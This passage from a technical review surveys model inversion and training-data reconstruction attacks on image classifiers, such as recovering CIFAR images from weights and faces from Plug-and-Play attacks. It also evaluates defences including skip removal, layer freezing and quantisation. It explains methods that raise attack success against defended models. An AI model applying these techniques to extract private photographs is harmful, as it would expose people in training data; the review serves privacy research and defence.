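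Here $g_i$ is the gradient of image $i$'s score, $y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)$, which measures how fast that score changes with each weight. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero unless the image lies on the margin, meaning its score is exactly 1. The weights are again a weighted sum with one term for each training image, but only the images closest to the decision boundary contribute.

A simple case shows how an attacker can separate the images in this sum. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the images that activate it. Suppose two images, A and B, activate one neuron, but only A activates another. Ignoring the multipliers, the first neuron's weights are A + B and the second's are A, so subtracting the second from the first gives B. A wider network has more neurons, so it can provide more of these different sums.

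The theorem requires a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying all the weights by a factor must multiply the output by a fixed power of that factor, which rules out skip connections and, beyond the first layer, bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). Training must use the logistic loss, take infinitely small steps, and continue forever after the network classifies every training image correctly. Real training can only approximate the infinitely small steps and the endless duration.

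The attacker doesn't know how many images there were, so they start with at least twice as many random candidates as they think there could be, half for each class. They then adjust the candidates and their multipliers until the weighted sum of gradients matches the weights as closely as possible. Penalties discourage negative multipliers and pixel values outside the valid range.

Haim and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from vehicles using 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each image has 3,072 values and one multiplier, so there are $500 \times 3{,}073 \approx 1.54$ million unknowns. The network has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, which gives it $3{,}072{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 \approx 4.07$ million weights, and each weight gives one equation. Even with 1,000 candidate images, there are only 3.07 million unknowns. The unknowns from the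 training set would outnumber the equations only if it had more than about 1,325 images.

The attack recovered dozens of slightly noisy images that closely resembled the originals. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on the margin. An attack that just searched for inputs with extreme outputs produced only noisy or blurred images from the same kind of network.

The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes through the data with very small starting weights in the first layer, and found that standard starting weights or much shorter training gave worse reconstructions. They also ran the attack 100 times and picked the best results by comparing them with the training images. A real attacker would have to tell good reconstructions from noise without those images.

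### Wider networks and other kinds of training

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended the method to several classes in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023), and to other loss functions and weight decay in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023). Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Training converges when this shrinkage exactly balances the updates from the training examples, and the weights are then again a weighted sum of gradients.

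Loo and colleagues (2023) studied very wide networks trained with squared error. Each weight in such a network moves so little that the gradients hardly change during training, which gives

$$\theta_{\text{final}}-\theta_{\text{start}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is now the gradient of the network's output for example $i$ at the starting weights. The attacker needs to know those weights, which are available when a company fine-tunes a public model. Squared error requires a particular output for every example, so examples away from any margin can leave a trace too. According to Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Loo and colleagues prove that an attacker can recover the entire dataset, but only in the limit of infinite width.

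*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) gives a threshold for networks of finite width with a fixed, random first layer and a trained last layer. Reconstruction becomes possible when the number of parameters is much larger than $dn$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of values in each.

Tansley and colleagues prove that an attack on such a model succeeds with high probability if the model is wide enough, and that less width is needed when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In their experiments with 100 training examples, the average reconstruction error fell as the network became wider. The guarantee is loose, because it only ensures that some reconstruction is less than a distance $\Delta$ from each training example, and $\Delta$ can be as large as the gap between the two most similar examples. It also assumes that the attacker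 finds the best possible solution, which may not happen in a real search.

Extra parameters therefore help an attacker recover individual examples, at least in small experiments. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that reconstruction attacks based on these conditions have worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple, fully connected networks.

### When different training sets fit the same weights

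Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that many different training sets can satisfy the equations that Haim and colleagues solve, so having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution.

In a network with one hidden layer, two images, $x+v$ and $x-v$, can replace an image $x$ if each has half the original multiplier, activates the same neurons as $x$ and has the same predicted class. The changes then cancel in every sum, and the weights fit the pair as well as they fit the original. Similarly, a weighted average can replace two images that share a label and activate the same neurons.

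The two new images can be arbitrarily far from the original if the training images don't span the whole input space. In handwritten digits, for example, a corner pixel may be black in every training image. No neuron then has any weight on that pixel, so the attacker could give it any value without affecting the equations. The 500 CIFAR images span at most 500 of their 3,072 dimensions, which leaves many directions for such changes, but the theorem doesn't cover Haim and colleagues' network, which has two hidden layers.

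An attacker who knows the valid range of pixel values can reject the more extreme alternatives. To test how much this knowledge matters, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, then started the attack from candidates at various distances. Every run ended with almost the same loss, between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions were worse the further the starting distance was from 1.

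They also shifted all the pixel values of CIFAR images by a constant before training. When the attacker didn't account for this, a shift of 0.5 left only vague traces of a few images, and a shift of 5 made the attack fail completely. The reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as the theory of merged images predicts.

These results show that the equations alone don't identify the training data. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary image classifiers are safe, because every attacker knows the usual range of pixel values. Refael and colleagues suggest a secret shift as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might work it out from the model.

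They also argue that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, because the alternatives can lie further from the real data as the weights approach an exact solution. Haim and colleagues, however, found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both may be right, because longer training also makes the equations hold more precisely, which helps an attacker who already knows enough about pixel values to rule out the distant alternatives.

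How much can be reconstructed also depends on the type of neuron. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose neurons raise their input to a power. With the first power, the equations determine only one weighted sum of all the images, and with the second, only a matrix of weighted products of pixel values. From the third power upwards, they almost always determine every image on the margin, if the network is wide enough and the images are linearly independent and of equal length. The pair $x+v$ and $x-v$ can no longer replace $x$, because $(x+v)^3+(x-v)^3$ equals $2x^3+6xv^2$, not $2x^3$.

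This doesn't explain why the attack on CIFAR worked. The substitution works for ReLU neurons because they behave linearly as long as the same ones stay active. For third powers, the theorem also requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for images with $d$ values. CIFAR images have 3,072 values, so they would need about 4.7 million neurons, but the network that Haim and colleagues attacked had 1,000 in each hidden layer.

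### Memorising shuffled labels

Class reconstruction doesn't seem to benefit from size in the same way. Torp and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, which has about five times as many parameters, on CelebA. The Plug-and-Play attack reached 49.7% accuracy against the larger network and 63.4% against the smaller one. The larger network was also slightly less accurate on new photographs (83.8% against 85.9%), which may account for some of the gap.

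Torp and colleagues, who removed most of the data in their deleted-pixel experiment, also tried to make networks memorise as much as possible by shuffling the labels of the FaceScrub photographs, so that each of the 530 classes contained pictures of different people. The networks could fit these labels only by memorising them. The last column of the table gives the average feature distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph with the same label.

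| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new photographs | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Correct | 100% | 95.8% | 0.768 |
| ResNet-152 | Shuffled | 99.6% | 0.1% | 1.249 |
| ResNet-18 | Correct | 100% | 95.0% | 0.781 |
| ResNet-18 | Shuffled | 99.4% | 0.1% | 1.251 |

The reconstructions from the networks with shuffled labels were much further from any training photograph in the class. Torp and colleagues conclude that memorisation doesn't cause leakage. The result does show that a network can memorise nearly all its training labels and still resist class reconstruction.

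But a class with shuffled labels contains photographs of different people, so it has no common face for Plug-and-Play to recover. The attack would have failed here even if the weights had stored every photograph exactly.

The networks may also have stored very little of each photograph. To fit a shuffled label, a network needs to store only about nine bits for the label and some way of recognising the picture, such as an unusual background. The training accuracy is therefore not enough to support Torp and colleagues' description of this as "full rote memorization" of the dataset.

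The experiment therefore doesn't show that individual photographs are safe. Testing that would require an attack that solves for particular training examples, like the one by Haim and colleagues. Their theorem doesn't cover ResNets, which have skip connections, but a small fully connected network trained on a few hundred images with shuffled labels would come close to its conditions.

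## Which parts of a network's design make inversion easier or harder?

How much a network leaks under the same attack depends on its design, but larger networks aren't reliably easier to invert. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) ran the Plug-and-Play attack on three CelebA face classifiers trained with the same settings. Attack accuracy was 86.08% for ResNet-18, 81.94% for DenseNet-121 and 71.06% for ResNeSt-50.

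### Why architectures are hard to rank

Accuracy explains little of the spread in a larger set of results from Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), although more accurate models tend to leak more and this might explain why the three networks differ. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* trained each network below on FaceScrub and attacked it with Plug-and-Play.

| Network | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
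|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 94.7% | 90.8% |
| RepVGG-B0 | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.4% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 82.8% |
| MaxViT | 96.9% | 80.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 94.3% | 77.6% |
| VGG-19 | 93.5% | 55.6% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 49.4% |

A network's accuracy doesn't explain how well the attack works on it. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-201 are almost equally accurate, yet their attack accuracies differ by 13 points, and MaxViT, the most accurate network, ranks in the middle for attack accuracy. Depth, given in layers by the number in most of these names, doesn't explain the order either. The attack did better on the shallowest ResNet in the table than on deeper ones, but it did better on the deeper VGG than on the shallower one.

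The way researchers train and attack a network can matter as much as its design. For an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Plug-and-Play reached 86.5% in Koh and colleagues' experiments, 88.2% in Torp and colleagues' and only 57.9% in Peng and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues skipped the final selection of the best images, a step that added about 13 points when Struppek and colleagues tested it on another network. That leaves about 15 points for differences in training, the people targeted and other attack settings, which is as large as the gap between ResNet-18 and ResNeSt-50 on CelebA.

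How easily a network can be inverted also depends on how well the attack suits its design. Peng and colleagues improved the Plug-and-Play attack by averaging its gradients over slightly altered copies of each image. On FaceScrub, this raised attack accuracy from 76.3% to 85.1% for DenseNet-121 and from 71.4% to 84.1% for ResNeSt-50. Changing only the attack therefore narrowed the gap between the two networks from 4.9 percentage points to 1.0.

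The standard evaluator may also bias comparisons between convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them. The evaluator is itself a convolutional network, so misleading features from another convolutional network may fool it more easily. MaxViT, which uses both methods, looks safer than ResNet-18 by the standard measure, but the two are about equal by Gemini's judgements of likeness.

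Liu and Zhu attacked two classifiers of iris photographs, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called Swin. They counted an attack as a strict success only if both the target model and a separate evaluator recognised the result as the intended person. In their tests, Han and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded for 90.67% of people with ResNet-50 and 20% with Swin. But ResNet-50 was 95.20% accurate and Swin 68.93%, so the result can't show that transformers are safer. The success rates for Swin and some of the comparisons between versions of the model also changed when Liu and Zhu rescored the images with an evaluator from the Swin family.

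Changing one part of a network while keeping the rest the same gives clearer evidence than comparing whole architectures.

### What a skip connection does

A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers. In a ResNet, each block computes a correction $g_i$ to its input $z_i$ and adds the two:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + g_i(z_i)$$

Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $z_i$, and $g_i'$ the rate at which the correction changes with its input. An attacker who works backwards through the block multiplies $\delta_{i+1}$ by the block's own rate of change, $1 + g_i'(z_i)$:

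$$\delta_i = \delta_{i+1} + \delta_{i+1}\,g_i'(z_i)$$

The first term comes from the skip connection and passes the gradient back unchanged. Suppose the layers inside each block shrink a gradient to a tenth of its size. Three blocks without skips would leave a thousandth of the gradient, while three blocks with skips would each multiply it by 1.1, making it about a third larger. This effect is why skips make very deep networks trainable, and Koh and colleagues suggest that it also helps attackers.

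DenseNets use another kind of skip. Each layer appends its output to the features it received, so later layers can read the earlier features directly:

$$z_{i+1} = [\,z_i,\; g_i(z_i)\,]$$

Removing this kind of skip does more than weaken gradients, because later layers then have to work from the newest features alone.

### Removing skips one stage at a time

ResNets and DenseNets group their layers into four stages. Koh and colleagues removed all the skip connections from one stage, trained the network from scratch and attacked it with Plug-and-Play. They did not test this on the third stage, which contains many of the parameters, because removing its skip connections greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The table shows attack accuracy.

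| Network | All skips | None in stage 1 | None in stage 2 | None in stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 73.2% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 83.0% | 74.8% | 78.8% | 58.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 74.9% | 55.4% | 59.3% | 20.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | 77.2% | 61.0% | 51.9% | 6.8% |

Removing skips from the last stage had the largest effect in all four networks, though the evidence for ResNet-34 is less clear. Koh and colleagues report both 80.6% and 71.9% for ResNet-34 without last-stage skips. If the higher figure is correct, removing skips from the second stage had a larger effect, since that gave 77.9%.

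The altered networks were also less accurate, which lowers attack accuracy by itself. Removing the last skip connections from DenseNet-169, for example, cut its accuracy from 94.3% to 72.1%. Koh and colleagues therefore saved each network at several points during training and compared versions of similar accuracy. In this comparison, removing the last skips still lowered attack accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points for ResNets and 30 to 35 for DenseNets. The team also found reductions with three other attacks and with a dataset of dog breeds.

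Koh and colleagues argue that the last stage matters because gradients start at the output and travel backwards, so damage there affects every earlier layer. MaxViT doesn't fit this explanation well. Removing later skip connections ruins a vision transformer's accuracy, so they could remove only those in the first stage. This still lowered the attack's accuracy against MaxViT from 80.8% to 25.2%, while MaxViT's own accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 95.1%. Some of the drop in attack accuracy may come from the evaluator. When people compared one reconstruction from each version with a real photograph, they clearly preferred the one from the unaltered network, but they chose it only 69.5% of the time, where random choices would give 50%.

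### Weaker gradients or different features?

Koh and colleagues found that, with or without the last skip connections in ResNet-101, the attack reached images to which the target model gave a probability close to 1. Without them, the evaluator classified many more of those images as the wrong person. Removing skip connections therefore does not simply block the gradients, because the attacker would then struggle to raise the target model's score.

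A likely reason is that a network trained without these skips learns different features. Torp and colleagues measured HSIC, an estimate of how strongly a network's internal signals depend on its inputs. In ResNet-152, HSIC after the third stage was 72.7 with all skips and 29.7 when the network was trained without skips in the fourth stage. The third stage kept its own skips, so removing those in the fourth must have changed what the earlier layers learned.

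RepVGG, a network whose skips its developers can remove after training, provides a useful test. During training, each block adds up the outputs of a 3 by 3 filter, a 1 by 1 filter and a skip. After training, all three are linear operations with fixed rescaling, so they combine into a single filter:

$$W_3 * z + W_1 * z + W_0 * z + b = (W_3 + W_1 + W_0) * z + b$$

Here $*$ means applying a filter, $b$ is a constant, and $W_0$ is the filter equivalent to the skip. The converted network has no skips but computes exactly the same function, so it has the same gradients. Attack accuracy against RepVGG-A0 was 85.2% before the conversion and 86.1% after. Skips therefore affect leakage through what the network learns while it has them, and removing them afterwards does not make the attack less accurate.

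### Removing the last skips as a defence

Koh and colleagues propose training networks without skip connections in the last stage. For ResNet-101, this lowered model accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4% and attack accuracy from 83.0% to 58.7%. They also tried two milder versions, which both kept more of the model's accuracy but gave less protection. One keeps the last-stage skips but multiplies their signal by 0.2, which gave 93.8% model accuracy and 71.1% attack accuracy. The other trains with all skips for five passes through the data and without the last-stage ones for another 95, which gave 94.2% model accuracy and 77.3% attack accuracy.

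Torp and colleagues' replication shows that the defence works better in some settings than in others. With the defence, attack accuracy on FaceScrub was 47.4% for ResNet-152 but 85.8% for ResNet-18, compared with 90.1% for an undefended ResNet-18. ResNet-18 has only two blocks in its last stage, so there were fewer skips to remove. On CelebA, removing the last skips from ResNet-152 reduced its classification accuracy from 83.8% to 53.7%, which leaves it of little use as a classifier. Weakening the skips instead of removing them did not restore classification accuracy in their FaceScrub test, where it was 86.9% with weakened skips and 88.6% with the skips removed.

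Even for ResNet-152, much of the benefit of removing the skip connections may come from the model's lower accuracy. When Torp and colleagues stopped an ordinary ResNet-152's training early, attack accuracy fell by about six points for each point of model accuracy lost. If that rate continued down to a model accuracy of 88.6%, early stopping alone would reduce attack accuracy to about 45%, close to the 47.4% achieved by removing the skips. This extrapolates beyond the measured range, and Koh and colleagues found a benefit at equal model accuracy. Still, a defence that lowers model accuracy by seven points needs to be compared with an ordinary model trained to the same lower accuracy.

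### Keeping private photographs out of the early layers

In *Model Inversion Robustness*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024) introduced TL-DMI, a defence based on transfer learning. It trains a network on public images, then freezes the early layers so that only the later ones learn from the private photographs.

Ho and colleagues chose which layers to freeze by estimating how much each layer matters for recognising faces and for inverting the model. They used Fisher information, which here measures how sensitive a loss is to small changes in a layer's weights. The loss was the ordinary classification loss for recognition and, for inversion, the distance between the features of a reconstruction and the average features of the person's real photographs. In a VGG16 network, the first few layers mattered most for inversion and the last several for recognition.

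This analysis led to a good defence, but it doesn't show that the early layers store private information. Early layers usually detect edges and patches of colour, which differ little between datasets. Changing the weights in these layers can disturb the features of a reconstructed face even if those weights contain nothing about the person.

The table shows results with and without frozen layers. The attack was Mirror for ResNet-50 and Plug-and-Play for the others.

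| Network and private data | Model accuracy, before and after | Attack accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 94.2% → 91.1% | 88.5% → 22.4% |
| ResNet-101, FaceScrub | 94.9% → 90.1% | 83.0% → 31.8% |
| MaxViT, FaceScrub | 96.6% → 93.0% | 79.6% → 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, VGGFace2 | 99.4% → 99.4% | 84.0% → 50.0% |
| ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | 75.1% → 79.5% | 91.9% → 60.9% |

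Lost accuracy can't explain these results. The ResNet-50 was as accurate as before, and the dog-breed classifier became more accurate because it kept useful features from its earlier training. Ho and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 with all its layers trained on the private photographs. It was about as accurate as the defended one, at roughly 91%, and the attack succeeded 91.7% of the time.

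They attribute the protection to having fewer parameters that encode private information. But in the small face network FaceNet64, 34.4 million of the 35.4 million parameters still trained on private photographs, so its capacity to store details of those photographs had hardly changed. Freezing the other million still cut the accuracy of the white-box attack KED-MI from 57.9% to 15.3% when its generator had trained on FFHQ. Which layers stay frozen seems to matter much more than how many parameters they contain. This fits Torp and colleagues' view that the defence works by changing which features the network uses.

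A defended FaceNet64 can still reveal a lot to an attacker who has more suitable public images. When KED-MI used a generator trained on other people from CelebA, the source of the private photographs, its attack accuracy was 73.4% against the defended network, compared with 86.7% without the defence. A better search also helps the attacker. The gradient-averaging version of Plug-and-Play raised attack accuracy against a defended ResNet-152 from 25.1% to 47.8%.

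### Rounding a network's numbers

Developers often store a finished network's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantisation. An ordinary network uses 32 bits for each number. An 8-bit version allows 256 different values and a 4-bit version only 16, and the software rounds each number $v$ to the nearest allowed one:

$$\hat v = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(v/s)\big)$$

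Here $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values, and clipping replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest end of that range. Many systems round the signals between layers as well as the weights.

Rounding these signals hinders a white-box attacker because a tiny change to the image usually leaves a rounded signal unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Liu and Zhu ran the white-box attack PLG-MI on 8-bit classifiers of palm prints. The gradient was zero at all 20 steps they checked for a vision transformer, and the software couldn't compute one for a ResNet-50.

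This obstacle is weak evidence of how much the model reveals. Attacks that only query the model don't need its gradients, and they still worked on 8-bit palm-print models, although those models were rounded differently from those in the gradient test. A white-box attacker could probably also get around the obstacle by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Liu and Zhu do this themselves when they adjust a rounded network to make it more accurate.

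They also prove a limit on how much rounding can change the information in a prediction. Let $C$ be a class drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, and $C_q$ the same for the rounded model. If rounding moves an average share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some classes to others, then for $M$ classes and $\varepsilon$ up to $1 - 1/M$,

$$\big|I(X;C_q)-I(X;C)\big| \le 2\big[h(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\log(M-1)\big]$$

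where $I$ is mutual information, $X$ is the input and $h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$. With 50 people and 1% of the probability moved, the change is at most 0.19 nats, while the most a prediction could contain is 3.91 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound covers single predictions, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from thousands of queries.

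Rounding a network's final outputs can't increase the information they contain about the input, though it may not reduce it either. Rounding inside the network produces a different function, whose outputs could reveal more or less about the input.

### Palm prints at different precisions

Liu and Zhu measured strict success for 50 people's palm prints with a ResNet-50, comparing ordinary rounding with their own privacy-aware method. Their method first estimates how sensitive each layer is to rounding and sets the layer's number of bits accordingly. It then measures the usual range of the signals between layers. Finally, it adjusts the rounding to recover accuracy, with a penalty if the people's classes move further apart than they were in the first rounded version. The privacy-aware model in the table uses 4 bits throughout.

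| Precision | Model accuracy | Reinforcement-learning attack | Boundary repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.0% | 54% | 20% |
| 8-bit | 98.0% | 40% | 30% |
| 6-bit | 98.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 4-bit, ordinary | 60.1% | 32% | 20% |
| 4-bit, privacy-aware | 96.6% | 26% | 12% |

The privacy-aware model more than halved the success rate of the reinforcement-learning attack, from 54% to 26%, while accuracy fell from 99.01% to 96.55%. This was much better than ordinary 4-bit rounding, which made the model much less accurate, but only slightly better than ordinary 6-bit rounding. With 6-bit rounding, the attack succeeded 28% of the time, a difference of one person out of 50, and the model was slightly more accurate.

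The privacy penalty probably contributes little to this result. In a separate test, Liu and Zhu adjusted the 4-bit model for accuracy alone, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded for 28% of people. Adding the penalty on class separation raised this to 34%, and adding limits on the rounding parameters lowered it to 24%. The differences between these rates amount to only two to five people.

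Lost information doesn't account for the whole pattern either. Liu and Zhu estimated the mutual information between palm prints and predictions at 3.77 nats for the 32-bit model. The estimate hardly changed at 8 and 6 bits, yet the reinforcement-learning attack's success fell by almost half at 6 bits. The predictions still distinguished the 50 people about as well, so the attack probably had more difficulty finding the right images. At 4 bits, before any adjustment, the estimate fell to 2.66 nats, but the attacks did no worse than at 6 bits. Boundary repulsion did better at 8 bits than at 32, though the difference was five people and could be chance.

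### Faces, irises and individual photographs

The effect of rounding also depends on the kind of image. Ordinary 4-bit rounding lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.0% to 74.4% on faces and from 95.2% to 21.3% on irises. The strict success rate of the reinforcement-learning attack fell from 57.9% to 53.6% for faces and from 90.7% to 34.0% for irises. Liu and Zhu suggest that an iris's fine texture needs more precise numbers than a face's broader shapes. In local image patches, fine detail made up about 41% of the signal for irises, 32% for palm prints and 9% for faces, which matches the order of the accuracy losses. The datasets also contain different numbers of people, and the attacks used different generators, so texture may not be the only cause.

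For irises, restoring the 4-bit model's accuracy removed almost all of the protection. The privacy-aware method raised accuracy to 92.7%, and the reinforcement-learning attack then succeeded for 86.7% of people, four points less than at full precision. Palm prints kept most of their protection after the same treatment, so a result for one kind of image doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

Rounding did even less to hide individual photographs from an attacker who sees a network's internal signals, and the choice of layer mattered far more. Liu and Zhu reconstructed faces from two layers of a ResNet-50 and scored them by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. From the earlier layer, similarity was 0.96 at full precision and 0.94 at 3 bits. From the later layer, it was 0.62 at full precision and between 0.56 and 0.61 at 3 bits.

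## How does the sensitivity of outputs to inputs guide the attack?

A white-box attacker improves an image in small steps, and the target model's gradients determine the direction of each step. A network that can recognise a person can therefore still resist an attack if its gradients point in the wrong direction or become too small to guide the attacker before the image resembles that person.

### From outputs back to pixels

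The input gradient of a class is the list of rates at which its logit changes as each pixel value changes. It plays much the same role for continuous inputs as influence does for yes-or-no features, but it describes only very small changes. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the logits $o_1, \dots, o_C$, so its gradient with respect to the image $x$ is a weighted sum of input gradients:

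$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}\,\nabla_x o_i$$

With cross-entropy, the weight is $y_c - 1$ for the target class $c$ and $y_i$ for every other class, where $y$ is the confidence vector. A step against this gradient raises the target's logit and lowers the logits of other probable classes.

An attacker who applies these steps directly to the pixels usually ends up with noise. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the target's logit changes at a rate of only 0.001 with each. If the attacker moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit, it goes up by about $150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5$. A person would barely notice the change, but it multiplies the odds of the target class by about 4.5. A few more such steps can bring the predicted probability of that class close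 to 1.

A visible change to a face, such as a wider nose, alters many neighbouring pixels together. The gradient does not inherently favour these coordinated changes over scattered ones. Peng and colleagues plotted the gradients that attackers follow on ordinary face classifiers and saw mostly noise, both with cross-entropy and with the hyperbolic loss of the Plug-and-Play attack.

### How a generator filters the gradient

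A generator $G$ turns a code $z$ of $k$ numbers into an image of $d$ values. Its Jacobian $J$ is a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and each column lists how fast every pixel value changes as one number of the code increases. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

Each entry of this gradient measures how far the pixel gradient agrees with one change that the generator can make. If the attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the code, the image changes by approximately

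$$G(z-\eta\nabla_z \mathcal{L}) - G(z) \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

This is always a combination of the columns of $J$. Any part of the pixel gradient that is perpendicular to all the columns disappears.

Suppose a generator produces a three-pixel image from a code that is a single number. Increasing the code brightens the first two pixels equally and leaves the third unchanged, so the generator's Jacobian is the column $(1,1,0)$. If the gradient of the target's score with respect to the pixels is $(2,4,5)$, the gradient with respect to the code is $2+4=6$, and a step uphill changes the image in the direction $(6,6,0)$. The third pixel doesn't change, even though the score is most sensitive to it, and the first two change equally, even though the score is twice as sensitive to the second as to the first.

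Peng and colleagues describe this filtering as implicit denoising. It ensures that each small step produces another image the generator can make, but it doesn't ensure that the image looks more like the right person. Many small steps can still lead to a realistic face that only the target model and the evaluator accept as that person.

### How much of the gradient survives

To measure how much of the pixel gradient the generator can use, Peng and colleagues define an alignment score:

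$$\cos\phi = \frac{\|P\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|}$$

Here $P$ projects the gradient perpendicularly onto the space of changes the generator can make, and $\phi$ is the angle between the gradient and its projection. A score of 1 means the generator can follow the gradient exactly, and 0 means it cannot follow the gradient at all. In the three-pixel example, the projection of $(2,4,5)$ is $(3,3,0)$, and the score is $\sqrt{18}/\sqrt{45} \approx 0.63$.

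Even random noise partly overlaps with the generator's directions, and its expected score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For StyleGAN2's code of $k = 512$ numbers and an image of $d = 150{,}528$ values, this is about 0.058.

The scores of ordinary networks were only slightly above this kind of baseline, for both small and large images. They also stayed low throughout the attack, while the target model's confidence rose steadily. The PLG-MI attack, whose generator takes the class label as an extra input, had higher scores. Peng and colleagues suggest that these higher scores may partly explain why the attack works so well.

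An attacker can make progress even when the alignment score is low, because the chain rule automatically discards the unusable part of the gradient, even if that part is very large. When Plug-and-Play attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, alignment scores were barely above the random baseline, but attack accuracy was 86%. The score also doesn't measure whether the remaining part of the gradient points towards the right person or towards some other face.

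### Training a network to have aligned gradients

Peng and colleagues predicted that networks with better-aligned gradients would be easier to invert, and tested this by training networks to increase that alignment. Because a developer doesn't know which generator an attacker will use, Peng and colleagues used the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to estimate which small changes keep a photograph realistic. They then added a term to the training loss that rewarded input gradients in those directions.

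The calculation takes a lot of compute, so the experiment used images of 64 by 64 pixels and only 100 people from CelebA. At this size, the decoder turns 256 numbers into 12,288 values, which gives a random baseline of about 0.144. The table shows the original FaceNet classifier and three versions produced by further training. The attack was a form of GMI that maximises the target's logit and uses StyleGAN as its generator.

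| Alignment score in training | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (original) | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

As the score rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose by almost three points even though the model became less accurate, which usually makes an attack less successful. When the score reached 0.406, attack accuracy fell well below its starting value. Peng and colleagues think that too much alignment harms the model's ability to recognise new photographs, so there is less for the attacker to recover. Attack accuracy also rose and then fell for a second architecture, IR152.

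The result supports the prediction, but the effect is small. Peng and colleagues ran each attack once, so chance may account for part of the three-point gain. The extra training could also have changed which features the networks used, not only the direction of their gradients.

To save computation, Peng and colleagues rewarded the alignment of the sum of all the classes' input gradients during training. Their proof that this also promotes alignment for the individual classes doesn't hold in general. Suppose only the first of two pixels can change realistically, and two classes have the gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Each gradient has an alignment score of 0.71, but their sum, $(2,0)$, has a perfect score of 1. This matters less for the experiment than for the theory, because they also measured alignment during an attack on the network with a score of 0.339, and it was clearly higher than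 for the original network.

Alignment predicts attack accuracy poorly across a wider range of networks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* fitted a regression of attack accuracy on the alignment score for 16 face classifiers, then tested it on 32 others with different defences or training methods. Higher alignment went with higher attack accuracy, but the pseudo-$R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.244 for the first group and 0.085 for the second. The score depends on the generator, the loss and the images the attack passes through, so it isn't a property of the target model alone.

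Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why some networks have gradients that look meaningful to people. They call a network off-manifold robust if its outputs change less when an image becomes unrealistic than when it changes in a realistic way. A gradient's component in any direction is the rate at which the output changes in that direction, so if unrealistic changes hardly affect the output, the gradient has almost no component in those directions and resembles a realistic change to the image.

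### Averaging over altered copies

An attacker can't retrain the target model, but can make its gradients less noisy by averaging them over altered copies of the image. Peng and colleagues used 50 copies at each step. Averaging keeps the parts of the gradient that point the same way for every copy and mostly cancels the parts that vary at random. If the noise were independent between copies, using 50 would reduce it by a factor of about seven.

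They tried two kinds of copies with Plug-and-Play, on three architectures and two face datasets. Copies with added random noise raised attack accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 points. Copies with small random crops, rotations and mirror reflections raised it by 5.2 to 12.7 points. For example, the transformed copies raised accuracy against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub from 81.51% to 93.76%.

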